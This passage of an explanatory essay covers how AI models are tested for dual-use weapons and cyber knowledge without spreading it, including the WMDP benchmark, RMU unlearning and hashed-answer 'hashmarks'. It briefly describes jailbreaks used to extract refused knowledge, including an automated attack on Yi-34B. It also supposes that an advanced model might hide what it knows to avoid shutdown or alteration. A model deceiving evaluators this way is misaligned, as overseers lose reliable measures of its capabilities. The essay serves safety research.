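# Testing AI Models for Dual-Use Knowledge Without Spreading It

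## Why a test of dangerous knowledge can also teach it

Companies and governments test AI language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for knowledge of subjects like virology, toxic chemicals and breaking into computers. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial work and serious harm. For example, laboratory methods for handling viruses help people make vaccines and would also help someone trying to start an outbreak. The testers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that anyone with a copy can use to score a model. AI researchers normally publish their benchmarks in full so that others can check the scores. When the subject is dangerous, the published questions and answers can also teach it to anyone who reads them.

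Separating dangerous knowledge from the rest would solve this problem, but Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, doubt that anyone can do so, at least in biology. They see no clear line around a list of purely harmful facts, only a "fuzzy penumbra" of intermediate cases. They point out that even a finding about how a common medicine works could help someone with bad intentions.

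### What a benchmark contains

The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, includes a benchmark that is about as small as possible. It has one question (the capital of Australia), one stored answer, called the reference answer (Canberra), and a rule that marks the model right if its reply matches. A working benchmark may have thousands of items built the same way. The scoring rule depends on the format. Multiple-choice items also include wrong options and are scored by comparing letters. When the model replies in its own words, a second model can judge whether the reply agrees with the reference answer. The tutorial does this for a set of computer-security questions, including one on how to store passwords safely.

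Researchers who write a benchmark ordinarily publish the questions, answers and scoring code together, and they may have little choice. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires every accepted paper in its 2026 evaluations and datasets track to make its data and code public by the deadline for final versions. NeurIPS (2026) allows narrow exceptions. Authors may keep a holdout set, which is a batch of questions withheld from all outside parties and used to check scores on the public ones, but the public portion should be the paper's main contribution. They may also put data behind a registration procedure as "an exceptional measure" when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. That procedure must be open to a large section of the public and grant access quickly. A weapons-related test could hardly meet these conditions, because vetting that quickly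 admits a large section of the public offers little protection.

The norm has good reasons behind it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments that test AI, advises evaluators to read the test items where they can, to help check that a benchmark measures what its makers intend. It adds that results others have reported on the same benchmark help validate new ones. Both checks are much harder when the makers keep the test private.

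### Verifying without learning

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes this conflict as a problem with two aims. An auditor wants to package what several experts know about a dual-use subject and share it with third parties, typically companies that want to find out what their own models know. As far as possible, the auditor wants to let the third parties check how much they already know, which Bricman calls knowledge verification, while preventing them from learning more, which he calls knowledge acquisition.

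No test can meet both aims completely, because confirming a correct guess teaches the guesser something. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question learns the answer once told whether they were right. Bricman accepts this and treats prior knowledge as a matter of degree. A program that tries every possible string of letters until one fits had no knowledge to begin with, while a model that finds the answer in a few tries already knew a good deal.

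Giving up on verification is not a solution either. Bricman wants to measure what models know so that governments can set rules in proportion to the threat. Underestimating that knowledge makes it easier for bad actors to turn the technology into a weapon, while overestimating it needlessly deprives everyone else of useful applications.

### Why an answer sheet works as a guide

Bricman writes that a conventional benchmark on bioterrorism would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reached the same view while building the public test of weapons-related knowledge described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They judged that a dataset of the sensitive information itself would make attackers more capable, so they wrote less sensitive questions instead.

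Piano tuning is a harmless example of how a test can teach. Suppose master tuners write a few hundred multiple-choice questions, including this one: when a tuner plays the F and the A just below middle C together, how many times a second should the sound pulse? The reference answer, about seven for the standard modern tuning, gives a beginner a target. The wrong options are useful too, because someone with an untrained ear would choose "not at all", and the answer sheet marks that as a mistake. Even without the answer, the question reveals that tuners count pulses, which is a large part of the technique.

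Every fact in a full set of test questions and answers may already be in a library somewhere, but a beginner there wouldn't know which two hundred facts to learn, or which of two conflicting books is right. The test set provides that guidance because experts have picked the topics, left out what doesn't matter and checked each other's answers. Tests with longer answers reveal even more, because their markers often work from a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, that domain experts help to develop. A rubric for "describe how you would tune this piano", for example, is more or less a set of instructions for tuning it.

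Most projects need many pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues argue that any one piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown. The hardest piece to acquire may be tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners seldom write down and that an answer sheet alone can't teach. The danger of a published test therefore depends on what its readers lack. It could be considerable for people who have the skills and equipment but are missing a few facts.

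### Information hazards and attention hazards

Most of this literature takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside false information, though it can also do damage. He distinguishes several ways the information can spread. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general notion that a prepared person could develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if it is already public.

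Bostrom argues that attention hazards matter even when the facts are already public, which is the usual reason for dismissing them. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from and must search widely for the effective ones. Experts who publicly concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities do that searching for him. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that such weapons were useful and developed them. Much later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme.

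The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that citing hazardous material can also spread it, even when the material is already public. Each citation seems nearly harmless, but together they eventually put dangerous technical details within everyone's easy reach. He deliberately left the references out of a paragraph he wrote about such material.

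In a benchmark, the reference answers are mostly a data hazard and the questions mostly an attention hazard, so hiding only the answers addresses the larger part of the problem but not all of it. Bricman, who proposes publishing questions with scrambled answers, concedes this. He also worries that conspicuous hiding could attract people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Bostrom's example of that effect is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

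None of this settles how much to keep secret, because the harms must be weighed against the benefits of openness. Bostrom catalogues the harms and leaves that judgement to others. Lewis and colleagues do some of the weighing, and one of their cases is relevant to tests that outsiders cannot check. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence, which seemed responsible but also kept most other groups from working on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original report on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. Secrecy had delayed the discovery of these errors, and it could also hide errors in a secret benchmark's answer key.

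### Who might learn and who wants to check

The obvious concern is that human readers will learn from the test, and how serious this is depends on who is likely to misuse it. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few sophisticated bad actors probably know the easily found facts already, or will find them, so publishing those facts does little harm and helps defenders. Publication is riskier when the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would fail to find even an easy fact on their own.

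A developer can also train a model on the test. If the answers are public, the developer can use them both as training material and to measure progress. Bricman raises the possibility that this would be worse than someone reading the answers, since a model that has learned to answer questions correctly on a sensitive subject is a more general tool than a short list of answers.

A model can also learn a benchmark's answers without its developer intending it. Companies train language models on very large collections of web text, which can include public benchmarks. The model may then repeat the answers to users who have never heard of the benchmark.

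People with a legitimate interest in a model's score don't strictly need the test questions to be public. Developers want question-by-question results so they can decide what to fix. Governments want the results to help them set rules, and they have long experience keeping secrets. Buyers and the wider public need only the overall score and some reason to believe it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

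Outside researchers need the test material itself to find flaws in the test, try it on new models and develop countermeasures. Li and colleagues object to private benchmarks because they limit scientific work on measuring and reducing misuse. But people who intend misuse want the same material, and posting it for download makes it available to them too.

### Contamination is a different problem

Benchmark makers also keep tests secret to prevent contamination, a separate concern that is easy to confuse with the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge. Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers during training, which can inflate its score. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares it to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. Their scores alone cannot distinguish them. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025),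 contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

The effect can be large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained three copies of a small open model and tested them on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The first copy trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5%. The second trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the six benchmarks themselves, repeated three times, and averaged 53.3%. The third trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 leaked items produced more than half the improvement that came from eighty times as much clean data.

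Secrecy helps prevent both contamination and the spread of dangerous knowledge, but these are separate harms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private only to protect the score, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme from 2026 that hides its test data for the same purpose. If a model trains on a leaked trivia quiz, the quiz loses its value as a test, but the leak does no other harm. A person who reads the answers to a test on making weapons can gain dangerous knowledge even if no model trains on those answers and every score on the test remains accurate.

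Contamination and the spread of dangerous knowledge also need different remedies. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes one response to contamination, a "living" benchmark whose makers keep replacing the questions. If contamination is the only concern, they can publish each batch when they retire it, but publishing retired batches of dangerous questions would spread more hazardous information. Conversely, removing everything hazardous from the questions makes them safe to publish but leaves the scores just as vulnerable to contamination. Even keeping a test set private closes only one route to inflated scores, *Benchmark Contamination* finds. NIST warns of another route during the test itself, since AI agents with internet access may find a published benchmark's solutions online.

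Contamination can teach a model the dangerous knowledge that a test is meant to measure. A model that has memorised the answer to a contest problem in mathematics can't necessarily solve the next one, so its score overstates its ability. But a model that has memorised a hazardous fact from a published test knows that fact and can pass it on. Its score on the leaked items is therefore correct, though it may still overstate what the model knows about the rest of the subject.

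### Four responses

Test makers can screen their questions until they are safe to publish, or publish real questions and conceal the answers. They can also restrict access. In EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit partnership, told the US government that some evaluations could themselves be an information hazard, and proposed access controls on detailed methods, test sets and results. It also suggested secure "sandboxes", closed computing environments, to reassure developers who hesitate to hand over their models' code and data. A sealed computer that hides each side's material from the other takes that idea further. The responses differ in who gets to see what:

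| Response | Who sees the questions | Who sees the reference answers | Who has access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish screened stand-in questions | Everyone | Everyone | Whoever runs the test |
| Publish questions with hidden answers | Everyone | The experts who wrote them, and anyone who already knows or guesses them | Whoever runs the test |
| Keep the test private | Its makers and parties they approve | Its makers and parties they approve | The developer, and any evaluator the developer lets in |
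| Run the test in a sealed computer | Its makers | Its makers | The developer |

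## Publishing screened stand-in questions: the WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is the best-known attempt to make a test of dangerous knowledge safe enough to publish. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in March 2024, together with more than twenty universities, consultants and companies. It now has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and anyone can download them with the answers. Each question is a proxy that is less sensitive than the knowledge its authors worry about, but that a model with that knowledge should usually get right. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who left the references out of his own paper to avoid spreading hazardous details, is one of the authors.

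Governments and the large AI companies were already building tests of this kind but kept them private. Li and colleagues object that this secrecy "limits further research into reducing malicious use", and that the private tests covered only "a narrow range of malicious use scenarios". Without a way to measure dangerous knowledge, a university group with an idea for making models safer can't show that it works. A defence built around a few scenarios may leave a model just as helpful to malicious users in all the others.

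### Questions close to the danger

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels of hazard. Red is the dangerous knowledge itself, and green is the general knowledge that a model ought to keep, such as ordinary biology. They chose WMDP's questions from the yellow level in between because these cover precursors, neighbours or components of red knowledge.

Suppose piano tuners wanted to keep secret the full procedure for tuning a piano by ear. The procedure, including the order of notes and the pulse rates, would be red, and the history of the piano would be green. A precursor is something people learn before the secret, such as why two strings at nearly the same pitch pulse when they sound together. A neighbour is a similar subject just outside the secret, such as tuning a guitar by ear. A component is one piece of the procedure, such as how to turn a tuning pin so that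 it stays in place. Someone could answer questions on all three and still be unable to tune a piano, but a person who can tune one would probably get most of them right.

Every question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. The scoring software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. Because the model doesn't have to write a reply, it still receives a score for what it knows even if it would decline to discuss the subject in conversation.

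The questions cover many topics within each field. In biology, they range from the history of weapons programmes to research methods in virology. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, and the chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to avoiding detection. But the fields are not equally represented. At launch, 2,225 of the questions were about cybersecurity, 1,520 about biology and only 412 about chemistry.

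The threat model, an account of who might misuse an AI system and how, also omits a good deal. The biology questions mostly test knowledge, and critics often reply that the real obstacle is getting equipment and materials. Li and colleagues answer that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and that knowing about worse threats increases the expected damage even if the obstacle remains. They also assume that the attacker can use a model only through its developer's service. Someone who has downloaded the model can retrain it, and WMDP does little about that risk. Multiple-choice questions also can't measure whether a model would give useful help at the right moment in a long project.

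### How the authors screened the questions

Experts in each subject first flagged any question they considered sensitive, based on their own views of the risks, and Li and colleagues removed every flagged question immediately. Discussions with academics and consultants then showed that most of the remaining worries were about biology and chemistry. Two more experts judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the dataset against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of certain military and dual-use technical information with foreigners.

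The procedure was cautious in the first round, where a single expert's objection was enough to remove a question. But the cybersecurity questions, more than half of the test, did not go through the second expert check. The whole process also depended on individual judgement, which is hard to avoid if, as Lewis and colleagues argue about biology, nobody can draw a clear line around the harmful facts. Li and colleagues admit that even the screened benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". They kept 122 especially hazardous questions private and used them to check the public ones.

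### A target for unlearning

Li and colleagues also intended WMDP as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. This second purpose is the most distinctive argument for publishing the benchmark. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests instead, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users can often get it out with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. If unlearning worked, a jailbroken model would have nothing dangerous to reveal. The developer could still give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model.

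The team's own method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works on those numbers. RMU retrains a few layers on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction and makes them much larger, which later layers find hard to process. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

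total penalty = forget penalty + α × retain penalty

The forget penalty is the average squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and a target point a chosen distance along the random direction. The retain penalty is the average squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles. The number α sets how strongly the training protects the model's other knowledge.

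Li and colleagues tried RMU on Yi-34B, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and its cybersecurity score fell from 49.7% to 29.0%, both close to guessing. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, its average score fell only two points, from 72.6% to 70.6%. But RMU also removed much of what the models knew about introductory virology and computer security, green subjects that Li and colleagues wanted to preserve. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

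The WMDP paper also reports an attempt to jailbreak Yi-34B with an automated attack, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts are a small sample, but the difference was large.

Unlearning researchers need their own copy of the test questions because they work by trial and error. Li and colleagues set up their first method by trying different layers, training lengths and values of α, measuring the results as they went. A private evaluator could score an outside team's finished model but would struggle to score every trial. A shared test also allows fair comparisons between methods. On Zephyr-7B, a smaller open model, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. The best of three earlier methods lowered it only to 43.8% and did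 more harm to general knowledge.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* points out that collecting truly hazardous information to delete it from models would itself be dangerous, because someone could leak or steal the collection. WMDP's stand-in questions also let researchers avoid handling red material, since they can train on related papers from the yellow level and test on yellow questions. They don't train on the test questions, because the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole subject rather than a list of answers.

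Because the questions are public, outside researchers have since been able to find a weakness in RMU. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied RMU to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its biology score fell from 79.2% to 22.9%. They then removed the four options and had the model answer the same questions in its own words. It almost never refused, and 91.2% of its replies were wrong. Yet in 13.8% of the replies, at least one of three AI judges found practical detail that could help someone do harm. The original model's figure was 45.0%, so RMU had helped, but the low multiple-choice score made the model look safer than it was.

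Lee and colleagues go further and reject the premise of unlearning. They argue that a model needs the dangerous knowledge to identify precisely which questions to refuse. They instead train the model to give dangerous answers only after a special marker, which the public never receives, and to refuse otherwise. This lowered the biology score to 17.9% and preserved slightly more general knowledge than RMU did. Like WMDP, the method assumes that attackers cannot get hold of the model itself. Researchers still disagree about whether to remove dangerous knowledge or control access to it, but both sides use the same public questions to support their case.

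### Two versions and a restricted reading list

Published descriptions of WMDP differ on its size and its unlearning method. Li and colleagues announced it with 4,157 questions and a method called CUT. By the time they presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2024, they had reduced the test to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with a closely related method called RMU. CUT was meant to make a model behave like a novice. It steered the model's activations using keywords from the subject, whereas RMU steers them in a random direction.

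The older figures still circulate, so a WMDP score may come from either version. The difference can be small. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the original biology questions and 63.7% on the revised set. Anyone who downloads the test now gets the shorter version. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, the release page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists about 3,670 questions, last updated in April 2024.

The WMDP researchers were more careful with some of the texts they had assembled for unlearning. For each of the two subjects, they collected a "forget" set representing the knowledge to remove and a "retain" set representing the knowledge to keep. They published the retain sets. The biology forget set consists of scientific papers, including those the question writers used as sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, provides it on request. Applicants must give their affiliations, name every collaborator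 who might see the papers, and agree not to pass them on without permission.

The papers may be restricted because the selection is itself sensitive, even though many of them are free to read and the questions drawn from them are public. CAIS lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget set, which amounts to a reading list that experts have already narrowed down. The restriction is fairly light, however. SecureBio lets applicants enter "N/A" for their affiliation and tells them to write in if nothing has arrived within 24 hours. Even so, Hugging Face's counter in 2026 showed only 565 downloads of the biology forget set, compared with about 25,700 of the questions.

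### Reading the scores

A low score on WMDP is usually stronger evidence about a model than a high one. In the piano example, someone who doesn't know why strings pulse almost certainly can't tune a piano, but a physics student could explain the pulsing without ever having touched one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may also come from memory, since many of the biology questions are based on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. They suggest that a high score should prompt closer examination, for example by biosecurity experts who try to get harmful help from the model.

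A low score is less reassuring after unlearning. An ordinary model that fails the yellow questions probably never learned the red material, whereas an unlearned model did learn it and may still retain it in some form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which alters only three layers, may hide knowledge more than remove it. When they tested CUT, further training on cybersecurity texts restored the lost score. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

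Most scores that developers report today are high. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 81.6% on the original biology questions in 2024, and Qwen2.5-14B, which anyone can download, comes close to that on the revised set. LLM Stats' *WMDP*, a page that tracks published results, lists only one model, Grok 4.1 Thinking from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a score of 84.0%. xAI's safety policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), includes WMDP among the benchmarks xAI uses, and the company's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has a section on the test.

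The same model card covers the Virology Capabilities Test, a much harder exam on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* surveys the tests that AI companies use, including WMDP, and judges the virology test substantially more informative. Leading models score above 80% on WMDP, which leaves little room to measure differences in their knowledge. The benchmark is still useful in unlearning research, where teams measure how far they can lower a model's initially high score.

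## Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

WMDP could be published with its answers because it leaves out the most dangerous material. In December 2023 Bricman proposed a different compromise. Experts would ask directly about the sensitive subject and publish their questions in plain text, but scramble each answer so that people could check a guess without being able to read the answer. He calls such a benchmark a hashmark, after the hash functions that scramble the answers.

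### How a hash hides an answer

Websites use hash functions to handle passwords. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code called a hash. The hash is easy to compute, but the only known practical way to recover the text from it is to guess texts and hash each one. When someone opens an account, the website stores only a hash of the password, so a thief who copies the database gets hashes instead of passwords. At the next login, the website hashes whatever the visitor types and compares the result with the stored hash.

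A small change in the text gives a completely different code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Someone who guesses wrong therefore can't tell from the codes how close the guess was.

The thief can still hash a whole dictionary and look for matches, and he can save the results to reuse on every database he steals. To prevent that reuse, websites mix a different piece of extra text, called a salt, into each password before hashing it. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, and the thief has to attack each one separately. The salt doesn't have to be secret, and it doesn't make any single password harder to guess.

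Slow hashing does that by making each guess take longer. A graphics card can compute billions of ordinary hashes a second, so security engineers designed functions that use a lot of time and memory. Bricman chose one called Argon2id. CFRG's *RFC 9106*, a specification from a research group on internet cryptography, requires every implementation of the Argon2 family to include it. Someone testing an AI model can wait longer than a visitor to a website, so Bricman suggests settings that use about 100 megabytes of memory and take roughly a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary processor.

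### From the experts' answers to a public test

The protocol needs several experts and an auditor, who coordinates them:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer with its question as the salt, and sends the auditor the readable questions and the hashed answers.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
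3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered, and every question on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash each reply together with its question, and count the matches.

This lets the auditor check the quality of the test without reading the answers. The third step also removes questions that the experts answered correctly but in different words, which would have been unusable anyway. But a mistake that all the experts share will stay in the answer key. Outsiders can't read the key to catch the error, and a developer whose model gives the right answer will see only a mismatch. The third step also discards anything that only one of the experts knows, and some of the most dangerous knowledge may be that rare.

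### What a minute per guess buys

Suppose the piano tuners publish a hashmark. One question asks which firm first built a piano with a fourth pedal that moves the hammers closer to the strings, and a trade directory lists 10,000 piano makers. Someone who knows nothing about pianos can hash every name in the directory until one matches. At Bricman's rate, on one processor core, that takes up to a week:

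| Task | Hashes needed | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Try every option of a four-option question | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Try a model's 100 best guesses at one question | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Score a model honestly on 1,000 questions | 1,000 | about 17 hours |
| Try 10,000 candidate answers to one question | 10,000 | about 7 days |
| Try a million candidate answers to one question | 1,000,000 | nearly 2 years |

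An attacker can shorten the week of computing by dividing the list among many cores. A hundred cores would get through the whole directory in under two hours. If a cloud company charges five cents an hour for each core, the bill is about eight dollars. Attacking all 1,000 questions with lists of that length would cost about $8,300, which might deter a hobbyist but not a government or a well-funded group.

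The auditor could choose a slower hash, but this slows honest testers by the same factor. At ten minutes per hash, an honest run of 1,000 questions takes a week on one core, while someone can still crack a four-option question within 40 minutes by trying every option. The protection comes from the number of guesses needed by someone who doesn't know the answer, which depends on the question.

### Which questions can work

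These figures rule out multiple choice, the format WMDP uses, along with yes-or-no questions and most questions about quantities. An attacker counting up from one would soon reach the seven pulses a second in the earlier piano question. Bricman says answers should be "obscure, yet unambiguous". Each answer must have only one correct form because "seven", "7" and "about 7" all have different hashes.

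He gives two examples of suitable answers: a chemical's standard name and its SMILES string, which represents the molecule as a line of text. A question asking for a SMILES string would have to specify a convention, because a molecule can have more than one valid string. For example, CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, the alcohol in drinks.

It is hard to write questions whose answers are both obscure and unambiguous. Things tend to have one agreed name because somebody has catalogued them, and the catalogue gives an attacker a list of answers to try. Some catalogues are so long that trying every entry would take a lot of resources, but an attacker with a little background knowledge can often narrow the list.

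Most of what a piano tuner knows fails one requirement or the other. Explaining how to turn a tuning pin so that it stays in place takes a paragraph, and no two tuners would write the same one. The question of which note to tune first has an unambiguous answer, but it is easy to find by trying all 88 keys. Whether an old piano is worth repairing fails both requirements, because it is a matter of judgement and the only possible answers are yes and no. Makers' names, model codes and patent numbers meet both requirements, but tuners don't use them to tune a piano.

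A hashmark on a dangerous subject would have the same bias. It could test whether a model recalls names and formulas, but not whether it can explain a technique, find out why an experiment failed or judge which of two approaches is more likely to work. Those abilities are closer to the tacit knowledge that Lewis and colleagues consider hard to acquire, so a model's score on a hashmark could overstate or understate how much practical help it can give.

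Test makers can make up for a shortage of obscure answers by combining several short answers into one. If a question asks for the first five notes to tune, in order, there are more than five billion possible sequences, and trying them all would take one processor core about 10,000 years. But a model that gets four of the five notes right scores zero, the same as one that gets none right. The hidden answer is also easier to find if an attacker can rule out most of the sequences as implausible.

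### Guessing with a model's help

An attacker can try the most plausible answers first, either by asking a language model the question a hundred times or by having it rank a long list of candidates. Bricman calls this "likelihood prioritization" and admits that the protocol's only defences against it are slow hashing and salting.

Suppose a model names the right piano maker once in a hundred replies. On their own, those replies are nearly useless to an attacker because he can't tell which one is right, but the hashmark lets him find it in under two hours.

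Bricman replies that the aim is only to make the search hard enough that attackers look for the knowledge elsewhere. That gives little protection when the list of guesses is short. Bricman also says that a model that produces the answer within a hundred tries arguably had some of the knowledge already. This is a fair point about the model, but the person using it could not tell which reply was right until the test confirmed it. By Bricman's own definition, that person has acquired knowledge from the test.

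The problem also gets worse with time, because nobody can withdraw a published hash and better models need fewer guesses to find the answer. A question that would have taken a 2023 model 100,000 guesses may take a later model ten.

Bricman was less worried that someone would use a hashmark to train a model. He argued that the hashes make a poor training signal because the model gets no credit for an answer that is close but not exactly right. That argument is weaker now that developers routinely train models on mathematics and programming with all-or-nothing rewards. The computation that hashing requires is still an obstacle, but only until the trainer has recovered the answers and no longer needs the hashes.

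### False scores and uncooperative models

A developer can run a hashmark, get a high score and announce a low one. It can also claim a perfect score without running the test. Bricman accepts that his protocol is useful only to people who want to know what their models can do.

Because the questions and hashes are public, outsiders with access to the model can run the test again, which they couldn't do with a private benchmark. But they can't test a model that the developer hasn't released yet, and governments may most want to know about a dangerous model before its release.

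Even when the tester is honest, a hashmark depends on the model's cooperation. It needs a written answer, so a model that refuses gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. WMDP can score even a model that would refuse to discuss the subject.

Models may also give answers that contradict their own internal representation of the facts. One mundane cause Bricman mentions is training that rewards replies people like over true ones. More speculatively, an advanced model might hide what it knows because it expects its developer to shut it down or alter it if it doesn't. Bricman thinks researchers could reduce contradictions of the mundane kind by adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs, but he expects these techniques to become less effective once a model has developed a strategy of deception.

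### Questions that attract attention

The readable questions in a hashmark remain an attention hazard. The hazard is worse because each question must have a single correct answer, so it usually has to describe a situation in enough detail to exclude every other answer. Anyone who reads the question about the fourth pedal learns that such a pedal exists and what it does. On some dangerous subjects, a question that precise could reveal more than its answer would.

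Bricman looks for a remedy in how people treat stolen passwords. Leaks of hashed passwords often contain millions of entries, yet experts don't put enormous effort into cracking each one. He suggests this is because there are too many of them and only a few belong to anyone important. A hashmark could copy both features by including many decoy questions that look relevant but matter little.

Decoys make the score harder to interpret. If only 10 questions in a set of 100 matter, a model that scores anywhere from 10 to 90 could have answered all ten correctly or none of them, because the 90 decoys could account for the rest of its score or all of it. A score above 90 guarantees that the model got some of the important questions right, and a score of 100 shows that it got all ten.

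Bricman calls the two extreme cases very unlikely, though possible. The chance that a model's ten mistakes would land on exactly those ten questions would be about one in 17 trillion if mistakes fell at random, but developers who use unlearning, or who remove dangerous papers from the training data, are trying to produce a model that knows the ninety harmless answers and not the other ten. If they succeed, their model scores 90, which looks alarming and only slightly different from the 100 that a dangerous model scores.

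The auditor could solve this by keeping a private list of the ten questions and asking developers for their results on each one. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's reading of the results, which is the kind of dependence the protocol was supposed to avoid.

Bricman also considers hiding the questions with a transformation that makes them unreadable to people while a model still responds to them normally, but notes that someone could then ask a model to translate them back. Another idea is to release the test in stages, with the correct answers to each batch forming the key that decrypts the next. A reader without the expertise could read only the first batch. But that batch would then get all the attention, and a capable model that missed a required answer could never attempt the rest.

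### Why a total still gives answers away

One improvement would be to tell people how many of their answers were right without telling them which. Bricman examines one possible tool, a cryptographic accumulator, which combines a set of items into a single code. It doesn't hide which answers are right, because anyone can still check whether a particular question and answer belong to the set.

Even a method that reveals nothing but the total score would leak the answers if people could use it repeatedly. Suppose an apprentice takes a 100-question piano test and learns only that she scored 40. She changes one answer, the wood in a certain maker's pin block, from maple to beech, and submits the test again. If her score rises to 41, the answer is beech. If it falls to 39, the answer is maple, and if it stays at 40, both are wrong. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, she could work out the entire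 answer key this way in 100 submissions.

With open-ended questions, an attacker can test many guesses at once by submitting a new guess for each of 1,000 questions. A total score of zero eliminates all 1,000 guesses. If the score is higher, he can resubmit half of the guesses, then a quarter, until he has found the correct ones.

Limiting the number of submissions would slow him down, but somebody has to hold the answers and count the attempts, which isn't possible with a file that anyone can download. Private leaderboards, where an organiser scores models on a hidden test, have a milder form of the same weakness. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* points out that developers can still tune their models to the hidden test by querying it repeatedly.

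A later version of that work, *CapBencher*, describes how to publish a test without fully disclosing the answers. The test makers rewrite each question to have several logically correct answers, then publish one chosen at random. For example, the correct answers might be the number of pulses a second and that number plus one. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the subject can then match the published answer only half the time, so a score well above 50% is strong evidence that the model was exposed to the answer key.

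This is a clever way to detect contamination, but it does little to keep dangerous knowledge secret. A reader who sees "8" in the answer key knows the true number is seven or eight, which may be all they need.

### Proving an answer without showing it

In a hashmark, experts hide the answers from the people taking the test. *P4Bench*, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, instead has the people taking the test hide their answers from everyone else and prove that those answers are correct. This is meant to prevent contamination in mathematics benchmarks without requiring the public to trust a single organiser.

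The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about it. A rough analogy is proving to a friend that you have found a small figure hidden in a crowded picture. You cover the picture with a much larger sheet of card and line up a small hole in the card with the figure. Your friend sees the figure but can't tell where in the picture it is.

P4Bench uses a mathematical version called a zk-SNARK. In the definition that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives, it lets someone prove that they know a secret value fitting a public statement, without revealing the value and without making the checker repeat the calculation. The proof is short, and anyone can check it without talking to the person who made it. A round of testing works as follows:

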